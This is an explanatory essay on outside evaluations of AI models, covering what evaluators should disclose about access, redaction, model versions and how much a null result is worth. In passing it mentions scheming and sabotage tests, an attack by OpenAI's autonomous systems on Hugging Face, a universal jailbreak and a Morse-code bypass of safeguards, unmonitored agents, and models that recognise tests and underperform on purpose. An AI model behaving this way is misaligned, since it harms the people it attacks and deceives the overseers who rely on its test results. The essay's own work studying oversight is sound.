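# What AI evaluators must disclose about the limits on their own work

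## How outside evaluations of AI models are arranged

In an outside evaluation, an organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI model built by another company (the developer) or reviews the developer's safety claims about it. Developers also test their own models before release, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives people or evades its controls. Outside evaluators check some of that work and add their own tests. Before a release, they need the developer's cooperation because only the developer has the model. They usually also need its agreement to publish what they found.

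### Who evaluates, and what they produce

Few organisations do this work. METR, a nonprofit, tests how well models carry out long tasks without human help and assesses the risk that a developer loses control of its systems. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave and builds tools for other researchers, and SecureBio tests for dangerous biological knowledge. Some governments have their own teams, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Commercial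 firms have also begun evaluating models. Irregular works on cybersecurity, and the consultancy Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards under a partnership described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Much of outside evaluators' work is capability testing, which measures what a model can do. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its overseers when deception would serve its goal. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. Developers often publish such results in a system card, the document in which they report how they tested a new model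 and what they found.

Other evaluators review a case that the developer has already made. Anthropic writes risk reports, which set out how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. In October 2026, METR reviewed one section of such a report, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the document (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Buck, of the safety group Redwood Research, separates "fact generation", such as running tests, from "evidence analysis", such as reviewing a company's argument, and finds it odd that people so often conflate them. The two call for different disclosures, because readers of a test result need to know about the model and the effort behind the test, while readers of a review need to know which documents the reviewer saw and whether anyone checked that the company's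 account in them was complete. Some projects do both. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and supplied information about their own practices.

Some third-party assessments are hardly a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, lists three purposes for third-party assessment: confirming the developer's work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff where they lack expertise or time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives two examples of outside involvement. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its own worst-case experiments, because few organisations outside the largest labs could have run them, and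 it changed the experiments in response. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited specialists to try out biological scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice. Both exercises may well have improved the safety work, but a reader who learns only that "external experts" took part cannot tell whether they tested the developer's conclusion or helped to produce it.

### One evaluation from contract to publication

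METR evaluated GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, in the usual stages, and each stage determined something that a reader of the result would want to know.

An outside evaluation starts with a contract. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with pre-release evaluators, though METR's own terms may have differed. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Read literally, that covers results from an early version that is never released, even after the finished model is on sale. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator under such a contract could need permission even to explain what it had agreed to. Evaluators have since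 won better terms on this point. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which it calls "meta-transparency". The parties also settle pay at this stage. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July, according to miclchen's timeline in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training. Developers often keep training and adjusting a model after they hand over a checkpoint, so the model that an evaluator tests may differ from the one released to the public. The developer also decides which parts of the system the evaluator can inspect. METR could read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning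 text that a model writes before its answer and that ordinary users often cannot see. This access matters most in tests for deception, because a model can give a harmless answer after harmful reasoning. OpenAI also gave some biology and cybersecurity evaluators a version without the usual safeguards. Evaluators want such a version because a model's refusal to answer a question about a virus doesn't show whether it knows the answer.

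The testing itself is limited by time, computing power and skill. METR had preliminary results on 1 August, 22 days after the first checkpoint arrived and six days before the release. Evaluators spend part of that time on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several methods: rewording prompts, training the model further on the relevant kind of task, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it that lets it search the internet or try again after a failure. UK AISI thought at the time that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a determined user might achieve. It allowed one to two weeks for a light, automated round of tests, including the write-up, and several weeks for the most thorough kind. By that standard, METR's three weeks were fairly generous.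 SecureBio spent eight days on two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The evaluator then sends its draft to the developer. OpenAI reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists METR's GPT-5 report among the works that evaluators published after such a review. The review can help the evaluator, because the developer's staff will notice if it has misunderstood their system. It also lets the developer redact, or remove, particular information before publication. How much a developer redacts varies widely, even between reports on the same company. Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Sixteen days later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR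 considered most informative. Readers know how much Anthropic redacted only because METR disclosed it at the top of each report.

The evaluator often publishes a report, and the developer publishes a summary in the system card. Other readers may receive further versions. For its pilot at OpenAI, which began in early December 2026, Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The evaluator's report can also include a statement of conditions, which describes the terms and limits of the work. Transluce has promised one that follows AEF-1, a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

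### Why the developer usually sets the terms

Anyone can test a released model through the ordinary paid service, and evaluators often do. For anything beyond that, they mostly need the developer's consent. The Frontier Model Forum leaves it to developers to bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". An evaluator that rejects the developer's conditions has to give up the access, while the developer loses little by rejecting the evaluator's. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi (2026), in an interview for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies' voluntary disclosures are "only based on their goodwill".

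Some jurisdictions have begun to regulate outside evaluations. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already ensure that qualified outside evaluators get adequate access, information and time. The EU wording leaves much room for dispute, especially over what counts as "adequate". *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes both provisions.

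Confidentiality gives developers another reason, and partly a good one, to control the terms. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the evidence to an evaluator, who then gives the public a reasoned conclusion. Buck calls this arrangement "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult, and the term captures the difficulty that the public receives a conclusion without the facts behind it. Legislators can face the same problem. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions in METR's November report, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research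 and Development at Anthropic* that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### The promises of autumn 2026

These arrangements drew little public attention until details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators had often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack, which arose much earlier in development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with some access to its internal systems, documents and people. Gyges (2026) quotes this passage in order to attack it in *Is METR A Meaningful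 Check On Anthropic?*. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, and by the end of the month six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that covers outside audits, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Anthropic opened its offices to a METR team in October. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, but several researchers thought the terms were much narrower than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should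 see or how they should report it. Evaluators who work inside a company will also learn more that they may not repeat, so it becomes more important for their reports to state the terms of their work.

### Conditions that can change what a result means

- which model the evaluator tested, and how it differed from the one that the public or the developer's own staff use
- what the evaluator could see and use, from ordinary queries up to internal documents and conversations with staff
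- how much time, computing power and elicitation effort went into the work
- who could change, delay or block the report
- what the developer redacted, and what the evaluator found but never published
- who paid, who used to work for whom, and how far the evaluator depends on the same developer for its next round of access

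## When a missing detail makes a result impossible to interpret

An evaluator could disclose hundreds of details about its work, but most would not change what a reader should believe. The useful ones help to establish what the evaluator tested, whether the test could have found the problem if there was one, and whether readers got to see what the test found.

Suppose a developer announces that outside experts looked for dangerous biological knowledge in its new model and found none. The announcement would read the same if the experts had tested an early checkpoint, or a version whose safeguards made it refuse their questions, or if they had found something and the developer had removed it from the report.

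The same questions apply when an evaluator reviews documents instead of running tests. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's risk report, so they could find weak arguments in it but had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had left out a relevant fact.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a report should contain enough evidence for readers to form their own view on hard scientific questions. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators such as METR, where Cotra works, are not lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on those questions. Cotra adds that this would help outsiders tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one, and accepts that confidentiality will keep any report from fully meeting this standard.

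### When an omission is fatal

An omission is fatal to a result when the plausible values of the missing detail support opposite conclusions. Otherwise it only widens the uncertainty.

Readers can often interpret a result without knowing exactly how many prompts the test used. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent prompts draw no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. For 400 prompts the limit would be about 0.75%. It would be careless for a report not to say which number it used, but readers would reach much the same conclusion either way.

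Whether an omission makes a result impossible to interpret also depends on the claim the result is meant to support. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. There could have been anywhere from four to 20, or between 0.24% and 1.2%. That range is enough to support a claim that fewer than 5% of responses were harmful, but it is too wide to show that fewer than 0.5% were.

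In the search for Air France Flight 447, not knowing whether the flight recorders' beacons were working had far more serious consequences. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. A year later, French investigators asked a team of analysts to map where the wreck probably lay, and the analysts had to decide how much weight to give that silence. According to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014), the team estimated that the ships' sensors would detect a working beacon within range about 90% of the time and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. The two beacons were mounted close together, so they were likely to survive or fail together. Allowing for this, the team put the chance of detection at 77%. With that figure,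 if a patch of seabed had a 20% chance of holding the wreck, the chance fell to about 5% once a ship had passed over it and heard nothing.

The team had doubts about the beacons, so it drew a second map assuming that neither had worked. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after one week, in an area that the listening ships had thoroughly covered but that the second map marked as high-probability. When investigators connected the one beacon they had recovered to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. The analysts concluded that both beacons had been dead, which would mean the ships could not have heard them. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already covered.

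### What a null result is worth

A null result means that a test looked for a problem and didn't find it. The problem may still be there, just as a search of the seabed can miss what it is looking for. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI models have a dangerous capability. A test with a detection probability of 0.9 finds it in 180 of them and misses it in 20. If the test never raises a false alarm, the 800 harmless models also pass. Of the 820 models that pass, 20, or 2.4%, are dangerous.

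This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If p is the chance of a problem before the test and d is the detection probability, the chance that remains after a null result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the problem exists and the test missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there was no problem to find.

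| Detection probability | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 15% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 19% | 49% |

Readers can use the same report even if they disagree about how likely the capability was before the test, but they need some idea of how likely the test was to detect it if it was there. A reader who starts at 20% should be much less worried after a null result from a good test, but barely less worried after one from a poor test. If evaluators write only "we found no evidence of the capability," readers can't tell which kind of test it was.

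The chance that a fixed set of prompts will detect a problem depends on how often the problem occurs. By Kaur's figures, a test of 520 prompts will almost certainly catch at least one harmful answer if the model answers one prompt in 100 harmfully. The chance falls to about 41% at one in 1,000 and about 5% at one in 10,000. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write many variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation between the answers, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

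Readers also need to know how large a weakness an audit can detect. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a method for finding the kinds of question on which a language model fails unusually often. In simulations with a planted weakness, the method confirmed it about 80% of the time only when the weakness raised the error rate by at least 36 percentage points, and one setting required 46. A null result from such an audit is therefore very weak evidence against a ten-point weakness.

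The rule for declaring a finding can matter more than anything else in the design. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether a model does better on the public form of benchmark questions than it should. In a simulation with 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a planted advantage of ten points, the paper's main statistical test flagged the advantage in 96% of audits. The full rule, which also allows for possible differences between the benchmark and the comparison questions, flagged it in 5%. There are good reasons to prefer the full rule, which hardly ever raised a false alarm. But for the same model and questions, a reader who starts with a 20% belief that there is an advantage should lower it to about 1% after "no advantage found" under the main test alone, and only to 19% under the full rule.

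### Findings that readers never see

Redaction can weaken a null result even if the test itself doesn't change. Suppose the developer removes half of all bad findings, without trace, from reports on the good test, which has a detection probability of 0.9. Readers then see a bad finding for a dangerous model only 45% of the time, so a clean report leaves the chance of a problem at about 12% instead of 2.4%.

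Redactions mislead readers when they leave no trace. When Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing from their review, readers knew they didn't have to discount its conclusions for redactions. An evaluator that has to accept redactions can still say whether they matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss in its November assessment of Anthropic. Readers of such a table still lack the evidence, but they know not to take its absence as a sign that the evaluator found no problems.

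Selection among tests can do more harm than redaction. Suppose five evaluators each run an independent test that has only a 0.3 probability of detecting a dangerous model. Only about 17% of dangerous models would pass all five, so if the developer discloses five null results, the chance of a problem falls from 20% to about 4%. If the developer instead picks one null result and publishes only that, the reader's estimate should stay very close to 20%, because almost any dangerous model would pass at least one test and the developer could nearly always find a null to publish. A reader who doesn't know about the other four tests would seem justified in lowering the estimate to 15%.

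The 4% figure depends heavily on the tests being independent. Evaluators who all test the same unsuitable checkpoint, or all use the same set of prompts, will tend to miss the same things. In the worst case, five tests provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a problem stays at 15%. Anyone summarizing several evaluations should therefore report what those evaluations had in common.

A veto has a different effect from silent redaction if the developer can block a report but not alter it. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, with the good test. They report 18 models as dangerous and 82 as clean, and the developers block all 18 bad reports. Two of the 82 published reports are wrong, the same 2.4% as before, so each clean report is as trustworthy as it would have been without the veto. But the published reports are misleading as a set, because anyone who counted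 them would conclude that no model was dangerous when one in five was.

Letting companies withdraw from a study can create a similar problem. In its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR let any participant leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't treat the participants as a fair sample of the companies that METR approached, although they can still trust what METR wrote about the companies that stayed. A public list of the evaluations under way would help with both problems, because readers would notice when a report failed to appear. A list wouldn't help if evaluators soften their drafts to avoid a veto, because the threat would then change the report without readers knowing, as silent redaction does.

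### Why positive findings survive poor conditions

Most limits on an evaluator's work cause the evaluator to miss things. Having a week less for testing, or being unable to see the chain of thought, will rarely cause an evaluator to find a capability that the model lacks. If an evaluator with poor access and only three days gets a model to produce a working attack on a computer system, the short deadline is a reason to suspect that more time would have turned up something worse, rather than a reason to doubt the attack.

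Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a problem before it is tested, and the test raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless models. A positive finding raises that chance to 96% if the test's detection probability is 0.9 and to 88% if it is 0.3, so in both cases the reader should conclude that the problem is probably real. A null result lowers the chance to 2.5% in the first case but only to 15% in the second, a sixfold difference. Positive findings are weaker when a test is very poor. At a detection probability of 0.05, a positive finding raises the chance only to 56%, because false alarms are then nearly as common as real discoveries.

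*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that, after one system's release, researchers discovered it consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code. Earlier tests in plain English, however many, could not have ruled out this weakness, but one discovery was enough to confirm it. The document concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

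Kaur argues that a null result can be more informative than a positive one, and this is right when the question is how often a model does something. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 prompts to learn whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. The higher rate would produce about five harmful answers. Finding none favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, while finding exactly one favours it less strongly. For rates below about 1.3 in 1,000, a single harmful answer is more informative than none. But when the question is whether a model can do something at all, Kaur agrees that a reproduced example is strong evidence and that a null result for a rare harm shows almost nothing.

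An evaluator who reports a positive finding should say which version of the model they tested, because a capability found with the safeguards removed may be out of reach for ordinary users. They should also say how many things they looked for, since a wide enough search will turn up something by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* measured this effect by shuffling a model's errors so that no real pattern remained and running its audit 50,000 times. On one benchmark, the audit still confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.4% of runs. Stricter settings cut that to 3.7%. The usual remedy is to repeat the finding on fresh data, and the report should say whether anyone did so.

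### When nobody knows the detection probability

Evaluators rarely know their detection probability, which is a fair objection to calculations that depend on it. But readers only need a rough estimate, and they can often get one from the conditions of the work. If a model refused most of the questions, the probability of detecting dangerous knowledge was low, however skilled the evaluator was. If the evaluator had several weeks to work with the version without safeguards, a very low estimate is hard to defend.

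To measure how often a test detects a capability, Kaur recommends running it on a positive control, a model known to have that capability. If the test finds the capability nine times out of ten, a null result on a new model is evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. For hidden behaviour, *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 concealed behaviours, so that auditors can measure how often their tools succeed. Success varied a great deal with the training method, and nobody knows which method best resembles the way a real problem would arise. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, and the measured rate would be too high for a new model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Positive controls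 therefore tend to overstate how often a test succeeds, but reporting their results is far better than reporting no rate at all.

If doubt remains, readers can account for both possibilities. Someone who starts at 20% and thinks a detection probability of 0.9 exactly as likely as one of 0.05 should end at about 12% after a null result. Learning the true detection probability would instead put them at 2.4% if it was 0.9, or 19% if it was 0.05. The analysts of the Air France search came to favour this approach, writing in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that a single map allowing for both working and broken beacons would have been better than the two separate maps they delivered.

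*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that uses the record of a testing campaign to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. Testers may check the limit as often as they like and stop as soon as it is low enough. Ordinary confidence limits don't allow this, because a tester who keeps checking will eventually get a misleadingly low limit by chance.

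The limit holds only if testers draw their tasks from the same mix that the model will be given in use, or know how the two mixes differ, and have a reliable way to recognise failures. Matching the mix is difficult. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Attackers' prompts may be closer to the test sets, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this against. A reader who doesn't know how the testers chose their tasks, or why they stopped testing, can't use the limit.

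### Long disclosures

A practical objection to asking evaluators for all this is that few people read long disclosures. Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 report covers an episode of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, but few readers of any report get that far. The blogger thezvi gave the episode a separate heading in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

One answer is to give the public, trusted institutions and the developer different levels of detail, as the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that test AI, suggests in *What information should AI evaluators share?* This also keeps dangerous material, such as working methods for getting round a model's safeguards, out of the public version.

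The public version should still list conditions in order of their effect on the conclusion. For each condition, an evaluator can work out what a reader should believe at either end of its plausible range, then put the conditions with the widest gaps first. The result might be 2% or 19% depending on whether the safeguards were on, so that condition belongs beside the main finding. Using 400 prompts rather than 520 would change the conclusion much less, so the prompt count can go in an appendix.

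## Which model was tested

Developers sell a model under a name, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but an evaluator tests one saved version of it, with particular settings, through a particular service. The version, settings and service can all change while the name stays the same, and some changes are large enough to reverse an evaluation's conclusion.

### What can change under one name

If the developer keeps training a model after giving the evaluator a checkpoint, the released model may score higher or lower than the checkpoint did. More training on code may make the model better at breaking into computers, while more safety training may make it refuse to try. Later training undermines null results most, because the released model may have gained an ability that the checkpoint lacked. Developers never release some versions to the public, and contracts may stop the evaluator from publishing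 anything about them.

Safeguards include the refusals a model has learned and the separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Tests with safeguards on tend to understate what the model knows, while tests with them off tend to overstate what ordinary users can get from it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI attached a warning about this to its capability tests of GPT-5.5. UK AISI also tested the safeguards themselves and, in six hours, developed a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that got past them on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. It is therefore unknown whether the jailbreak still worked on that version.

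A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, and users usually can't see it. It can make a model more cautious or more forthcoming, so its effect on a result is hard to predict. Reasoning effort is the setting for how long a model works on a problem before answering. More effort usually raises scores, so a null result at low effort is weak evidence. Tools such as web search usually raise scores too, although search can also lead a model to poor sources.

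The interface can also affect a model's scores. Evaluators mostly use the API, through which programmers send requests to a model, while most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on nine benchmarks, using seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers sent identical prompts to both interfaces within seconds of each other and repeated every question five times. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, though the gap varied a lot between systems and benchmarks. For ChatGPT, it was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chatbot by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly and changing the reasoning and sampling settings, which sometimes helped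 but didn't reliably close the gap. Developers don't generally reveal which checkpoint answers a given question, so the researchers could match each chatbot only to the nearest documented API model. Part of the gap may therefore come from different checkpoints.

The API and the chatbot may also draw on different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared product recommendations and found that ChatGPT's website relied mainly on editorial and review sites, while its API leaned towards manufacturers and brands. A test for commercial bias could easily find more of it through the API.

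Many companies may run the same open-weight model, since anyone can download its files. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and found scores from 80.5% to 86.2% on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. Some providers save money by storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision, which can reduce accuracy. Others accept shorter inputs, so a long task may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

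Developers often update a model without announcing it, which is why *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) calls even a model identified by name "a moving target." Nobody can predict which way an unannounced update will move a result, but if a report gives the dates of testing, readers can at least tell which results came before a known change.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, a nonprofit, test a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The preview scored 76%, and 88% when ARC Prize lifted its limit on computing power. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates the cost of those runs at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle.

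OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the same set of puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Anyone who relied on the 88% would have overestimated the released model's score at medium effort by 35 points.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could handle images, which the preview couldn't, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computing power. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but hadn't trained the released model directly on the puzzles. With so many changes, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop. Computing power probably accounts for a good part of it, since even the preview's cheaper run cost about $200 a puzzle, while the released model at medium effort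 cost $2.52 a puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2 set.

The released model's scores also depended on how ARC Prize counted missing answers. At medium effort, o3 returned 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so a complete run would have scored between 53% and 60%. At high effort, it returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. Counting the missing 63 as wrong would have given about 30%. Reporting 82% would have made the released model look roughly as good as the preview, while reporting 30% would have made it look as if extra effort hurt performance. ARC Prize kept the high-effort run off its leaderboard because it had noticed that the answers returned first were more often right.

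ARC Prize handled the change of version well. It put a notice at the top of its original post, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, saying that the released o3 wasn't the version it had tested. Readers who find an old result through a search engine need such a notice on the same page.

### Chatbots' answers to voters

Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The firm Dewey Digital took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was one in three for Claude, one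 in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web. NPR reported both statements in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Gardner's October announcement named the seven products but did not specify the model versions or interfaces. It left the full methodology to a final report after the election.

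Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A safeguard that sends voters to an official website, for example, would make Claude more reliable for the public than for a tester using the API. But how much this could explain depends on the share of Claude's answers that came through the API. If half came through the API, and about 57% of those were wrong, Claude's website could have been as accurate as ChatGPT, with one answer in ten wrong. If only a fifth came through the API, at least one in six of the website's answers must have been wrong, even if every API answer was wrong. The announcement didn't give the share, so readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's explanation could account for Claude's result.

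Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.4 points, which is small beside the 23 points between Claude and ChatGPT and so favours the nonprofit. But Wang and colleagues switched off web search wherever they could, and answers about this year's polling places and deadlines depend heavily on search. A direct comparison with published numbers would be better evidence. Asking the website 100 voting questions would produce about ten wrong answers if its true error rate were one in ten, and about 33 if it were one in three. The nonprofit may well have done something like this, but readers can't tell from "comparable" how many questions it asked or how close the results were.

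Even if Anthropic is right, the API result matters to some voters, because a campaign or local newspaper that builds its own election chatbot on the API may get Claude without those safeguards.

### A protocol that scores the whole service

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, propose giving up the model's name as the unit of measurement. Their protocol, also known as IBIB, attaches each score to a combination of eight things:

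- the model
- the serving route, meaning the company and connection through which requests reach it
- the numerical precision of the weights
- the reasoning effort
- the limits on input, output, images and tool calls
- the tools
- the required format for answers
- the evaluator's own testing software

Changing any of them creates a new system, whose score must come from a new run. Before a run, ten checks test whether the route can carry out the tasks at all.

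The researchers tested eleven systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They ran one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three providers at the same stated precision. It scored 26.12 out of 100 through DeepInfra, 62.25 through CoreWeave and 68.27 through a provider they don't name because its terms forbid benchmarking. DeepInfra accepted at most four images per request, and some tasks needed 13. CoreWeave advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) but cut them off at 32,768. Someone who saw only the model's name and the score of 26.12 would have concluded that the model was very poor at office work.

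Each provider had only one run, so some of the difference between 62.25 and 68.27 may be due to chance. The researchers finished their list of checks only after the DeepInfra and CoreWeave runs, so they can't claim to have predicted those failures. In another comparison, Qwen3.8-27B scored 77.38 on one service and 82.54 on another, but the testing software also differed. The range they give for that gap, 0.11 to 10.60 points, accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs.

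The evaluator's own rules also affected the scores. One system, built from two GLM models, scored 41.10 overall after failing nearly all the tool and database tasks. In 23 of its 24 formatting failures, it had wrapped a correctly formatted answer in ordinary prose, which the protocol forbade. More forgiving software would have recovered most of those answers, though nobody knows how many were right. The same system had passed all ten preliminary checks, so passing them doesn't guarantee that a route will work.

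All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and has a commercial interest in persuading them that a model's name is a poor guide to what they are buying. None of its products was among the eleven, but the company built the tasks around its own systems and keeps them private, so outsiders can't check the scores. The authors disclose all this, and also say they found no documented case in which a provider's limits were blamed on the model in a published benchmark. Their results are good evidence that the route can matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

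### Carrying a result over to the released model

Under Stenstrom and colleagues' rules, no score carries over from one version to another. Evaluators who test before release can't be that strict, because the final version may not exist until the testing period ends. They need evidence that the difference between the tested and final versions doesn't affect their conclusion.

If the developer has only added filters since the test, a result about what the unfiltered model can do still stands, and the evaluator needs to test only the filters. If the weights are the same but the public will use a different interface, the evaluator can check whether the result holds there by sending the same prompts through both interfaces at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did. Outsiders usually have to take the developer's word that the weights are the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*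 (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that any claim about an exact checkpoint needs evidence about that checkpoint's weights, and that without it the claim should cover only the named variant or the model family.

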